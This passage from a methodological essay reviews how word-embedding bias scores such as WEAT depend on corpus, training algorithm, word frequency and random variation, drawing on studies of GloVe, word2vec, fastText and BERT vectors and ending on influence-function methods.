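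### Studies that find more agreement

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, report that gender and ethnic bias is generally consistent across embeddings. One of their checks compares the bias of occupation words with women's share of each occupation in the United States. In all three sets of vectors below, occupations with more women lie significantly closer to words for women, but the strength of the relationship varies a lot:

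| Vectors | r² | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec, Google News | 0.462 | 0.68 |
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 0.127 | 0.36 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 0.085 | 0.29 |

r² is the share of the variation between occupations that the bias scores account for, and the correlation is its square root. The two GloVe sets give similar results, as they did for Lauscher and Glavaš. Switching from word2vec to GloVe makes a bigger difference, but also changes the corpus.

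The level of the scores differs too. Occupations with equal numbers of men and women have a bias close to zero in the Google News vectors, but Garg and colleagues found a slight shift away from zero in both GloVe sets. "Consistent" therefore fairly describes the direction of the bias, but not its size.

Garg and colleagues also compared word vectors that differ only in the algorithm used to make them. The vectors come from historical American texts and Google Books, with one set per decade from 1910 to 1990. One version uses skip-gram, and the other uses a method that directly compresses a table of word associations. Across all decades, r² was 0.235 for skip-gram and 0.266 for the other method, so the choice of algorithm hardly mattered on this task.

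Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, compared four algorithms on the same tweets from 2018. They trained separate vectors for each US state and Washington, D.C., and measured how far certain groups of words leaned female. They then checked whether this bias tracked differences between the states. The values are r², with a minus sign where the relationship is inverse:

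| Words and statistic | Skip-gram | CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat words and women's pay relative to men's | −0.61 | −0.37 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Crime words and women's share of state legislators | −0.49 | −0.33 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Science and technology words and women's share of mathematics and computing degrees | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

All four algorithms give the same direction of association in every row. For example, the more that words such as *dangerous* and *scary* lean female in a state's tweets, the less women there earn relative to men. The strength of the association varies between algorithms, by a factor of almost three for the crime words.

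Skip-gram looks best, but the choice of pairs favored it. Each of these three pairs had the strongest relationship for its statistic in an earlier skip-gram analysis by Friedman and colleagues. Pairs selected because they work well with one algorithm will tend to work less well with others.

These two studies are compatible with Lauscher and Glavaš's findings. They mainly test whether scores put occupations or states in the right order, and two algorithms can rank them similarly even if they give different sizes for a bias, or if only one gives a bias above zero. The studies also use mostly common words, for which Lauscher and Glavaš found good agreement too.

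### The measure and the word lists

The bias measure also has to stay the same, although some changes to it are harmless. Lauscher and Glavaš got nearly identical effect sizes when they replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors. Garg and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 between scores computed the two ways. Such agreement is expected for vectors scaled to length 1, because the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

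The choice of words can matter much more. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) compared *door* with *curtain*. *Door* was the more male of the two when the gender words were *masculine* and *feminine*, but the more female when they were *man* and *woman*. The effect size was the maximum possible both times, because a WEAT with one word in each list always gives 2 or −2. The effect size is the difference between the two words' scores divided by their standard deviation, which for two scores is half the difference, so its magnitude is 2 however small the difference is.

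Word lists may also explain part of the gap between two studies of GloVe's Common Crawl vectors. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between occupation scores and women's share of jobs, while Garg and colleagues found 0.36. The two teams used different lists of occupations, bias formulas and scales for women's share. Most of the gap must come from differences in procedure, since the corpus and algorithm can explain little of it.

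### News articles from Common Crawl

The amount of bias in the texts used by the studies so far is unknown, so there is no way to tell which algorithm is right when two disagree. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, tried to solve this by choosing texts whose differences in bias they believed they knew in advance. They took 520,798 articles by 47 American news outlets from Common Crawl and sorted them into liberal, neutral and conservative groups. They inferred from psychological research on the values of liberals and conservatives that the groups would differ in bias about gender, ethnicity and religion, with neutral outlets in between.

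They compared four ways of making vectors:

- word2vec
- a "frequency-agnostic" algorithm, which tries to stop rare and common words from getting systematically different vectors
- BERT, a contextual model already trained on other text, after further training on the articles
- averages of the vectors that BERT computes for each occurrence of a word in the articles

The table gives the WEAT effect sizes for liberal, neutral and conservative outlets, in that order:

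| Method | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | −0.15, −0.17, 0.23 | 0.06, −0.06, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.00, −0.30 |
| Frequency-agnostic | 0.63, 0.61, 0.76 | 0.56, 0.68, 0.66 | 1.17, 0.80, 1.18 |
| BERT, further trained | 0.28, 0.04, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.66, 0.42 | 0.87, 1.24, 0.44 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.33, 0.41, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.43 | 0.48, 0.49, 0.52 |

None of the methods recovers all the expected differences. It is also unclear which direction counts as correct, because Spliethöver and colleagues predict positive scores for liberal outlets and negative scores for conservative ones, but their accuracy measure rewards higher scores for conservative outlets.

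Checking the position of the neutral outlets avoids this problem, because they should be in the middle either way. They are in the middle in three of the twelve comparisons (word2vec on religion, and averaged BERT on ethnicity and religion), fewer than the four expected by chance.

The scores depend more on the method than on the outlets. On the same articles, the highest and lowest scores from different methods differ by 0.53 to 1.48. Scores for liberal and conservative outlets differ by at most 0.60 under any single method.

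The word2vec results deserve little weight, because those vectors had almost no correlation with human ratings of word similarity (between −0.03 and 0.07). Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that the corpus was too small. But the frequency-agnostic algorithm, also trained from scratch on the same articles, reached correlations of 0.46 to 0.57, so the word2vec training itself may have gone wrong. The BERT results have a different limitation, since they partly reflect the text BERT was trained on earlier.

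The expected differences may also not exist. Nobody measured the bias in these articles independently, and readers of conservative news may hold different values even if the articles contain no difference that WEAT can detect.

### Does word2vec exaggerate its corpus?

The corpus itself can serve as the standard of comparison. Ethayarajh and colleagues asked whether words in skip-gram vectors are more gendered than they are in the Wikipedia text behind the vectors. Their score for a word w uses the difference between the vectors of a gender pair, such as x = *man* and y = *woman*:

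score of w = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

If training reproduced the co-occurrence statistics perfectly, this would equal a constant times log(P(w|x) / P(w|y)), which is the PMI-based bias score. They could therefore calculate what each word's score should be from the text alone and compare it with the actual score. They averaged over ten gender pairs. The table shows the average size of the scores, ignoring their direction:

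| Words | Number | Expected from the corpus | In the vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gendered by definition, such as *queen* | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as *nurse* | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Neutral, chosen at random | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Skip-gram roughly doubled the gender association of the first two groups and left the neutral words unchanged on average. Individual words varied widely. *Nurse* went from −0.190 to −1.047 (negative scores lean female), while *doctor* moved closer to zero, from −0.135 to −0.059. *Architect* went from leaning female (−0.063) to leaning male (0.162).

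Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order association. In their account, *nurse* also shares many neighbours with female words, which pulls it closer to them than direct co-occurrence alone would.

The calculation relies on two estimated constants. An error in either would raise or lower all the expected scores together, so it could not easily produce a large change in two groups and none in the third. The choice of stereotyped words is a more serious concern, because they come from biased analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in word2vec vectors trained on news. Words whose bias word2vec tends to exaggerate were more likely to be on that list, so the amplification for stereotyped words in general may be smaller than measured.

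The experiment covers only skip-gram. GloVe may not exaggerate the same words, and its trained bias terms make the same comparison harder to interpret.

### Why no fixed share belongs to the corpus

It is tempting to ask what percentage of a bias score comes from the corpus and what percentage from the algorithm. Usually there is no such percentage. Suppose two algorithms give these effect sizes on two corpora (the numbers are invented):

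| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Algorithm 2 | −0.1 | 1.2 |

If one researcher tests corpus A with algorithm 2 and gets −0.1, and another tests corpus B with algorithm 1 and gets 1.5, we can't tell how much of the 1.6 difference is due to the corpus, because the algorithms also differ.

Starting from a score of −0.1, changing the corpus first adds 1.3 and then changing the algorithm adds 0.3, so the corpus seems to account for 81 per cent of the difference. If the algorithm is changed first, that adds 1.5 and changing the corpus then adds only 0.1, so the corpus seems to account for 6 per cent. Both calculations are correct. Their average is 44 per cent, but averaging them is only a convention, and a third algorithm or corpus would give another number.

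The effect of the corpus depends on the algorithm, which statisticians call an interaction. If the bottom right number were 0.0 instead of 1.2, changing the corpus would add 0.1 under either algorithm, and the question would have a clear answer for these four scores.

The effects of corpus and algorithm probably interact in real embeddings. If an algorithm exaggerates the associations of *nurse* and weakens those of *doctor*, its effect on a score depends on which associations the corpus contains. The WEAT effect size also can't exceed 2, so a more biased corpus can raise a score of 1.4 by at most 0.6, but a score of −0.1 by up to 2.1.

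Published results suggest that this happens. On European American and African American names, GloVe scored 1.2 on Wikipedia and 1.5 on Common Crawl, a difference of 0.3. Word2vec scored −0.28 on Wikipedia (in its CBOW version) and 0.58 on Google News (in the tests by Caliskan and colleagues), a difference of 0.86. This is only weak evidence, because the two algorithms were compared on different pairs of corpora.

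A proper test would fill in the missing combination, CBOW or fastText trained on the same crawl text as GloVe.

### Vectors from different years

Differences between the 2014 GloVe vectors and the 2017 fastText vectors also don't show how stereotypes changed in those three years. Both sets are "Common Crawl vectors", but they differ in crawl, size, cleaning and algorithm. Bailey and colleagues' lower effect size for fastText is therefore not evidence that English had become less centred on men by 2017, and they did not interpret it that way. GloVe's 2024 vectors have a similar problem because they use the same algorithm as the 2014 vectors but different sources.

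Training one algorithm on successive crawls would give a better comparison. A brief search found no study that does this with Common Crawl and measures association bias, though one may exist.

The nearest match is *DUKweb* (2021), a study of British websites by Tsakalidis, Basile and colleagues. They trained separate skip-gram vectors for each year from 2000 to 2013 on .uk pages from the Internet Archive. To test whether the vectors detect changes in meaning, they ranked about 48,000 words by how far their vectors had moved between 2000 and 2013. These included 65 words, such as *tweet* and *tablet*, that had gained a new meaning after 2000 according to the *Oxford English Dictionary*. With their basic method, 21 of the 65 were in the top tenth, compared with the six or seven expected by chance. The vectors do detect real change, but most of the words that moved furthest were not on the dictionary's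 list.

Tsakalidis and colleagues' yearly corpora also differ in size. Their tables contain 108 billion co-occurrences for 2000, 1.7 trillion for 2012 and 394 billion for 2013. The archive combines crawls by several organizations, and the researchers did not know all the settings those crawlers used. They did not test for bias, but they published the co-occurrence tables for every year, so someone could calculate PMI-based gender scores from them without training a model.

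Spliethöver and colleagues measured bias by year in text from Common Crawl, sorting articles by publication date rather than by crawl. Using the averaged BERT vectors, they found that gender bias changed little from 2010 to 2021, while bias about ethnicity and religion rose. They used the same 47 outlets throughout, which removes one source of error. But the number of dated articles grew from 13,237 in 2010 to 64,658 in 2021, and each outlet's share may also have changed.

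Garg and colleagues kept the source more constant by training GloVe on *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005, in three-year windows. They found that words for Islam moved closer to words for terrorism after the attacks of 1993 and 2001. A change in the mix of websites can't explain that result, but it could reflect either more reporting on terrorist attacks or a change in how journalists wrote about Islam.

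### When vectors need alignment

Two training runs produce vectors in different coordinate systems, because training starts from random numbers. The second set may look like a rotated copy of the first. The 2017 and 2021 vectors for *president* could then be very different even if the word's use hadn't changed.

This doesn't affect WEAT, because rotating all the vectors in a set leaves the angles between them unchanged. Researchers can therefore score each crawl separately and compare the scores. *Compass-aligned Distributional Embeddings for Studying Semantic Differences across Corpora* (Bianchi, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2020) also notes that methods based on word lists don't need alignment. Researchers do need alignment when they compare a word's vector in one crawl directly with its vector in another, for example to find out which job titles' vectors moved most.

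One way to align two sets is to rotate one of them after training. Tsakalidis and colleagues did this by finding the matrix Q that minimizes

|W₁Q − W₂|, with QᵀQ = I

Here W₁ and W₂ are the tables of vectors for the two years, and the condition limits Q to rotations and reflections, which preserve the angles between vectors. The method assumes that most words have kept their meaning, and it works only with words that occur in both years.

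Di Carlo, Bianchi and Palmonari (2019), in *Training Temporal Word Embeddings with a Compass*, avoid rotation by giving all periods a common reference during training. Their method uses the fact that word2vec keeps two vectors for each word, one for its role as the word to predict and one for its role as a neighbour:

1. They train CBOW on the text from all periods together, which gives both tables of vectors.
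2. They freeze the table for the words to predict. This is the "compass".
3. For each period, they train a new table of neighbour vectors on that period's text alone, while the compass stays fixed.

The new tables share one coordinate system because they are all fitted to the same compass. In tests on news articles, which included matching *Clinton* in 1997 to *Reagan* in 1987, the method did as well as or better than more complicated ones. Bianchi and colleagues found that the method's reliability depends mainly on how much vocabulary the corpora share.

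That should not be a problem for two large English crawls. But the compass reflects the average of all periods, so it may make the crawls look more alike than they are. If one crawl is much larger, the compass will mostly reflect that crawl. Anyone who runs WEAT on such vectors should therefore repeat the test on separately trained vectors.

### A sound comparison of two crawls

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the association between science and men weakened between a 2017 crawl and a 2023 crawl. A convincing design would hold everything constant except the year:

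1. Keep only websites that appear in both crawls, and take the same number of words from each site in both. If a site has 900,000 words in 2017 and 300,000 in 2023, use 300,000 from each.
2. Extract, deduplicate and tokenize the two sets of pages with the same software and settings.
3. Train one algorithm several times on each corpus, with a different random starting point (a seed) each time.
4. Use the same word lists and formula throughout, and report the raw difference of means next to the effect size.
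5. Repeat the comparison with a second algorithm, in case the change appears under only one of them.

The researcher also needs a control to measure how much two corpora differ when time plays no role. To shuffle the dates, the researcher tosses a coin for each website and, on heads, swaps the site's 2017 text with its 2023 text. The two resulting corpora still match in sites and size, but each now mixes both years. The researcher then trains vectors on them as before and records the difference in bias.

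Suppose the real crawls differ by 0.20 and the researcher repeats the shuffle 19 times. If none of the shuffled pairs differ by more than 0.05, the real difference is the largest of 20, which would happen by chance one time in 20. If several shuffled pairs differ by 0.25, a difference of 0.20 is no evidence of change. Swapping whole websites is better than swapping single pages, because pages from one site resemble each other, and splitting them between the shuffled corpora would make the corpora too similar.

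The control can't separate a change in what people write from other changes that affect many sites at once, such as longer menus or more text from language models. A page in the 2023 crawl may also have been written long before 2023. Sorting pages by publication date instead would help, but dates aren't always available. Spliethöver and colleagues could not find one for about a fifth of their articles, even though news sites usually provide them.

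Matching websites also narrows the conclusion. Paris and colleagues estimate that only about 40 per cent of domains persist from crawl to crawl, and long-lived sites probably differ from the rest. A change on the matched sites would be good evidence about those sites, but it would not show that the whole web had changed in the same way.

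## Word frequency and random variation in bias scores

A word's vector can be closer to male words than to female words even if the training text contains no stereotypes. Vectors reflect how common a word is as well as which words appear near it, and in most large corpora *he* is far more common than *she*. Chance also affects vectors, especially those of rare words. A researcher who sees only the final bias score can mistake either effect for a stereotype in the text.

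### Common words lean towards men

Most bias tests use a few short word lists. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) instead scored up to 100,000 words, using the 840-billion-token GloVe vectors and fastText's English crawl vectors. They used the single-category WEAT, which also produced the occupation scores in the original WEAT paper. It subtracts a word's average similarity to male words from its average similarity to female words, then divides the result by the standard deviation of all those similarities. The female words were *female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers* and *daughter*, and the male words were *male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his* and *son*.

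Of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe, 774 lie closer to the male words. In fastText the number is 651. The published totals also give the percentage of male-leaning words in each frequency band:

| Frequency rank | GloVe | fastText |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | 93.0 | 83.0 |
| 101–1,000 | 75.7 | 63.1 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 63.6 | 56.8 |
| 10,001–100,000 | 53.9 | 56.5 |

Caliskan and colleagues see this as evidence of a "masculine default" in online English. They also suggest that fastText's lower figures show that women's representation improved between the 2014 and 2017 corpora. But the algorithm also changed, from GloVe to fastText, and among the rarest words in the table fastText leans slightly more male than GloVe.

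The 77 per cent includes every word that leans male, however slightly. Of these 774 words, 196 have an effect size below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect, and only 49 have one above 0.8. If the method shifted every score 0.2 towards men, correcting for this would cut the share from 77 to 58 per cent. Correcting for a shift of roughly 0.26 would eliminate the male majority.

### Word classes and topics

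Caliskan and colleagues also sorted the 10,000 most frequent female-leaning and male-leaning words by part of speech:

| | GloVe, female | GloVe, male | fastText, female | fastText, male |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nouns | 7,819 | 7,844 | 8,581 | 8,109 |
| Verbs | 769 | 594 | 482 | 613 |
| Adjectives | 857 | 495 | 570 | 524 |
| Adverbs | 133 | 45 | 55 | 69 |
| Other | 422 | 1,022 | 312 | 685 |

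They conclude that verbs are associated with men, who are stereotyped as more active, and that adjectives and adverbs are associated with women. The table only partly supports this. Verbs and adverbs both lean male in fastText and female in GloVe. Adjectives lean female in both, though only slightly in fastText. The most consistent difference is in the "other" row, which in GloVe's male list is mostly numbers, dates and measurements.

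For each gender, Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words that leaned clearly toward that gender and automatically grouped them into 11 clusters of similar words. The male clusters include big technology companies, engineering, sports, religion, and war and violence. The female clusters include beauty, fashion, cooking, and health and relationships, and two consist of pornographic terms and sexual profanities. *Girl*, *Mom*, *teen* and *Asian* fall into those two clusters.

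Some clusters clearly reflect web text. One female cluster contains advertising words in capitals, such as *CLICK* and *FREE*, and another contains words typical of article titles, such as *Acne*, *Diet* and *Yoga*. A corpus with fewer pages from shops and lifestyle sites might not have produced them.

### Bias in a shuffled Wikipedia

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and colleagues tested whether word frequency alone can produce a gender score. They moved every word in the 2021 English Wikipedia (about 1.7 billion words) to a random position. This kept the word counts but destroyed the contexts, so *nurse* was no more likely to appear near *she* than its overall frequency implied. They trained word2vec (skip-gram) and GloVe on each of five shuffled copies and averaged the scores. They used the same sixteen gender words as the study of Common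 Crawl vectors.

This treatment removes any stereotype, but frequent words still leaned male. With both algorithms, the male lean grew with frequency and was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. About 11,800 of the 222,144 words in the vocabulary are that common, including all of the top 1,000. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and very slightly male with word2vec.

The only difference between the male and female words that remains after shuffling the text is how often they occur. *He* is more than three times as common as *she*, and the eight male words together occur 24.8 million times, compared with 8.4 million for the female ones.

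The PMI-based score, which divides out the frequency of each group, had no clear dependence on word frequency in the shuffled text, though it leaned slightly male throughout. The results on the real Wikipedia were similar, and no frequency band leaned strongly towards either sex on average.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2023) give some idea of the mechanism in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*. In a shuffled corpus, all words have the same neighbours apart from random noise. Common words have enough neighbours for the noise to even out, so their vectors are close together. Rare words have noisier counts, so their vectors scatter. *He* is more common than *she*, so it tends to lie closer to the other common words. In the real Wikipedia, GloVe also places words of similar frequency close together at every frequency level, which would explain why its rare words tend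 to lie closer to *she*.

The effect is hard to remove by adjusting the software. Valentini and colleagues tried 78 combinations of settings across word2vec, GloVe and fastText, and similarity depended on word frequency in all of them. Replacing cosine similarity with a measure based on straight-line distance did not help.

### Making *he* rarer

In the same study, Valentini and colleagues then took otherwise ordinary text and deleted random sentences containing *he* until the word occurred a million times, then 100,000, then 10,000, while *she* stayed at about 3.3 million. Because the deletions were random, the remaining occurrences of *he* had the same kinds of neighbouring words as before. The researchers scored about 4,400 words by subtracting each word's similarity to *he* from its similarity to *she*.

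The three algorithms reacted differently:

- With GloVe, frequent words moved towards *she* as *he* became rarer, and rare words moved towards *he*.
- With word2vec, frequent words also moved towards *she*, but the rest barely changed.
- With fastText, words of all frequencies moved towards *she*. Once *he* was rare enough, the average score was female in every frequency band.

GloVe's rankings could even reverse. When *he* was rarest, *war* and *battle* looked more female than *hostess*, while *lioness* could look more male than *wrestler*.

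Deleting sentences with *he* also deletes their other words, and reducing *he* to 10,000 occurrences can remove up to 15 per cent of Wikipedia's 78 million sentences. The remaining text contains less about men, which could change the vectors of *war* and *battle* through their shared neighbours. However, Valentini and colleagues found much the same pattern with *rich* and *poor*. *Poor* occurs only about 160,000 times, so removing it affects at most 0.2 per cent of the sentences. Frequency is therefore probably the main cause in both cases.

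The experiment also changes word frequencies far more than switching corpora normally would. It takes *he* from more than three times as common as *she* to 300 times rarer. Two crawls might differ in this ratio by a factor of two, which would cause much less distortion.

### How much of the 77 per cent is left

These experiments show that the 77 per cent figure is unusable as a measure of how male web content is. GloVe would produce a majority of male-leaning words among the most frequent ones even from meaningless text with the same imbalance between *he* and *she*. The artefact would also make the percentage decrease down the table, as it does from 93 to 54 per cent.

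Shuffling shows that the artefact exists, but there is some reason to think that the artefact doesn't explain the whole score on real text. Valentini and colleagues looked for the directions along which vectors vary most and found that frequency was prominent in both real and shuffled Wikipedia, but more so in the shuffled version. Real contexts give the training other patterns to fit, so subtracting a shuffled score from a real one would probably remove too much.

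The PMI-based results, however, suggest that frequent words on Wikipedia don't appear in male contexts more than rare words do, since the direct counts would probably show such a difference and they don't. This evidence isn't decisive, because a PMI-based score misses associations that come from shared neighbours, and results from Wikipedia may not hold for Common Crawl.

A shuffled control for the Common Crawl vectors would be a better guide. Anyone who knows how often each word occurred can make one without the original pages, by generating a random text with the same word counts. The published GloVe vocabulary is in order of frequency but doesn't include the counts, so they would have to be estimated.

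Word frequency casts less doubt on the topic clusters than on the headline figure. Frequency alone would not put jewellery words such as *earrings* on one side and electronics words such as *circuit* on the other. The part-of-speech comparison is weaker. Among the 10,000 most frequent GloVe words, 1,187 lean strongly male and 611 strongly female, so a list of female-leaning words must include more rare words to match the length of a male-leaning list. Some of the differences between the lists may just be differences between common and rare words.

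A WEAT with two target lists is partly protected from frequency effects. If the science words and the arts words are about equally common, frequency should shift both lists' scores by a similar amount, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of the shift. This protection fails if one list is much rarer than the other. Valentini and colleagues recommend using gender lists with similar average frequencies. They also suggest duplicating documents until the two groups are equally common, which is difficult when each list has many words. Bailey and colleagues took a rough version of the first precaution by comparing frequency ranks.

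### Pronouns and the mix of websites

The ratio of *he* to *she* in a web crawl depends on which sites the crawler visits. If news sites used *he* 9,000 times and *she* 3,000 times per million words, and shopping sites used each 500 times (the numbers are invented), a crawl with a larger share of news text would have a higher ratio.

| Corpus | *he* per million | *she* per million | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
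| 40% news, 60% shops | 3,900 | 1,500 | 2.6 |
| 10% news, 90% shops | 1,350 | 750 | 1.8 |

If news publishers block the crawler and their share drops from 40 to 10 per cent, the ratio falls from 2.6 to 1.8. Frequent words would probably lean less male, even though journalists and shopkeepers were still writing the same text.

Something similar could explain the difference between the 2014 and 2017 vectors. Caliskan and colleagues would then be right, in one sense, that women's representation had improved, because the corpus would mention women relatively more often. But counting pronouns would show this more directly, and more frequent mentions wouldn't mean that the contexts had become less stereotyped.

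### Names and racial bias

Names vary even more between corpora than pronouns do, and tests of racial bias usually depend on them. The best demonstration of the problem comes from van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), who used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*. They trained a word2vec model on a sample of tweets from all the areas together, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They used a WEAT to measure whether African American names lay closer to unpleasant words than European American names did. They repeated the whole process five times and averaged the scores.

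They then compared the scores with other evidence about each area: implicit bias measured by the Implicit Association Test, how warmly people said they felt towards each group, white residents' answers to political surveys, and residential segregation. The table shows the strength of each relationship, with an asterisk marking those significant at the 5 per cent level.

| | No controls | Social and economic controls | Control for name frequency |
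| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 |

The minus signs in the first column mean that areas with more racial resentment among white residents had *lower* anti-Black scores on Twitter. The column would support WEAT if the signs were positive.

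Van Loon and colleagues attribute both halves of the table to name frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and word2vec tends to place rare words near other rare words, so a rare name ends up closer to the unpleasant words. Where few Black Americans live, few tweets contain African American names, and the WEAT score rises regardless of what people say about anyone. After they controlled for the share of African American names among all the names in the test, none of the five relationships was significant.

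They call the original relationships spurious. That fits implicit bias well, where the relationship weakens from 0.23 to 0.06. It fits segregation less well, because the relationship only weakens from −0.19 to −0.12, and losing significance does not necessarily mean it is zero. Name frequency also closely tracks the Black share of the population, so controlling for it could hide a real difference in how people write in those places.

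The Common Crawl tests of racial bias have the same weakness. A crawl with more sports pages or local news may contain names in different proportions, and that alone could change the bias scores. Van Loon and colleagues tested only word2vec, so the size of the effect in GloVe's web vectors is unknown. At a minimum, anyone who compares racial bias between two crawls should report how often each name occurs in both.

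### Differences between training runs

Word frequency shifts bias scores in a consistent direction, so the male lean remained after averaging the scores from five random shuffles of Wikipedia. Averaging does reduce chance variation, and repeating the training shows how large that variation is.

Some of the random variation comes from the training program, which starts from random numbers. Changing only that starting point usually makes little difference to gender scores, but changing the documents matters more. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, found with several algorithms that the distances between a word and its nearest neighbours were highly sensitive to small changes in the corpus, such as including or leaving out particular documents. In a talk about the work, they gave the example of a researcher who studies attitudes to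 marijuana by listing the words closest to *marijuana* in sports news, a science forum and the decisions of a US appeals court. The sports news list may look like a finding about sports journalists in general even if a few articles produced half of it.

Antoniak and Mimno recommend the bootstrap for dealing with random variation in scores. The researcher draws documents at random from the corpus, putting each one back, until the sample has as many documents as the original. About 63 per cent of the original documents then appear at least once, some several times. Repeating this many times and training a model on each sample gives a range of scores for the same word pair. Antoniak and Mimno advise averaging over several samples and never relying on a single model for distances between words, especially with a small corpus.

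The effects are weaker in large corpora. *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures* (2022) cites earlier work in which stability rose with corpus size and was higher within one subject area than across several. This suggests that embeddings of common words are fairly stable in a corpus of 600 billion words, but those of a rare job title or surname may be less so, because it may occur as few times in the whole crawl as a common word does in a small collection.

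Short word lists make this worse, because every word in a list counts equally. In the Wikipedia counts, *her* occurs 3.7 million times and *hers* 5,706 times, but each counts for one eighth of the female average. If the cosine for *hers* is off by 0.08, the average is off by 0.01. The usual WEAT p-value doesn't cover this error, because it is calculated as if the vectors were exact.

### How GloVe-V estimates the error

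Retraining on dozens of samples is impractical for a corpus the size of a crawl. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes GloVe-V, a method that estimates the error of each word's vector from a single training run.

GloVe fits a word's vector w and its neighbours' vectors v to the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. GloVe-V takes the neighbours' vectors and the constant terms from the finished model and treats them as fixed. The only unknown left for word i is then its own vector, and finding it becomes an ordinary regression:

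log X_ij − b_i − c_j = w_i · v_j + error

Each neighbour j supplies one data point, as in fitting a line through a scatter plot, except that there are 300 slopes to estimate instead of one. The regression uses GloVe's own weights f(X_ij), so frequent pairs count more. The method then works in three steps:

1. It measures how badly the fitted vector reproduces the word's log counts. This gives an error variance, σ², which is the weighted sum of the squared errors divided by the number of different neighbours minus the number of dimensions.
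2. It converts this into the uncertainty of the vector itself, with the standard formula for weighted regression: Σ_i = σ² (Σ f(X_ij) v_j v_jᵀ)⁻¹, where the sum runs over the word's neighbours.
3. It carries the uncertainty over to the bias score. One way is to draw many slightly different vectors from the estimated distribution and recompute the score for each draw.

As an example of the second formula, suppose that the vectors are one-dimensional, σ² is 0.25 and every neighbour's vector is 1. A rare word has five neighbours, each with a count of 10 and so a weight of 0.18. Its variance is 0.25 / 0.9, which gives a standard error of 0.53. A common word has 100 neighbours, each with a count above 100 and so a weight of 1. Its standard error is √(0.25 / 100), or 0.05.

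Vallebueno and colleagues applied GloVe-V to the Corpus of Historical American English, using texts from 1900 to 1999. They ran three WEATs. One compared male and female names with career and family words. The other two compared male and female terms, one with mathematics and arts words and the other with science and arts words. The career and family test had the largest effect size, which was significantly larger than that of the mathematics test (p < 0.001) but not that of the science test (p = 0.11). Without the error estimates, a researcher would probably have ranked all three tests by effect size.

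The method also removes the need to leave out rare names. In the same corpus, Vallebueno and colleagues measured whether Asian surnames lay closer than white surnames to words that describe people as outsiders, such as *devious* and *bizarre*. The most frequent surnames gave a larger bias than the full list. Vallebueno and colleagues suspect this is because those surnames belong to historical figures such as Mao. Given the results from the shuffled corpora, frequency itself may also have contributed.

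GloVe-V has limits that matter for web vectors. It requires the co-occurrence table, which people who download finished vectors don't usually have. It works only for words that co-occur with more distinct words than the vector has dimensions. In a corpus of *New York Times* articles, 36 per cent of words met this condition for 300-dimensional vectors, compared with 96 per cent for 50-dimensional ones. It also uses only one of GloVe's two vectors per word, whereas the published 2014 vectors are the sum of both.

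Carlson and colleagues used the regression only as a quality check. With their minimum count of 20, the trained vectors came closest to the regression's best fit. This shows that the vectors fit their counts well, but it doesn't provide a margin of error for a bias score.

GloVe-V's main limitation is that it treats the corpus as fixed. A job title that occurs thousands of times on a single website may have a small estimated error, even though adding one site to the crawl or removing one could change its vector completely. A bootstrap that resamples whole websites would reveal this sensitivity. Conversely, a rare word used in the same way on many sites may look stable in that bootstrap but have a wide margin of error under GloVe-V. Neither method corrects for the frequency effect. In a large shuffled corpus, a common word could have a narrow margin of error around a male score that has nothing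 to do with its contexts.

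## Tracing a bias score back to documents

A margin of error shows how much a bias score might vary, but not which texts produced it. Brunet and colleagues ask how much the score would change if someone removed one document from the corpus and trained the vectors again. Retraining is feasible for a single document but impractical for each of the 1.4 million newspaper articles in one of their corpora, so they developed a way to use a trained model to estimate the effect of removing each document.

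### Differential bias

They call the change in the score the document's differential bias:

Δ = B(w) − B(w′)

B is a bias score such as WEAT, w is the set of vectors trained on the whole corpus, and w′ is the set trained without the document. Suppose the WEAT score for science and arts is 1.140 with an astronomer's obituary in the corpus and 1.136 without it. The obituary's differential bias is the difference, 0.004, so it raises the score slightly. A document with a negative value lowers the score. The same definition works for a paragraph, everything by one author or all the pages of a website, as long as the removed text is a small part of the corpus.

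### Estimating the change without retraining

The estimate relies on influence functions, a technique from robust statistics. Training stops where the loss is lowest, and removing some data moves that minimum. The slope of the new loss at the old minimum indicates the direction of the new one, and the slope and curvature together give an estimate of how far away it is.

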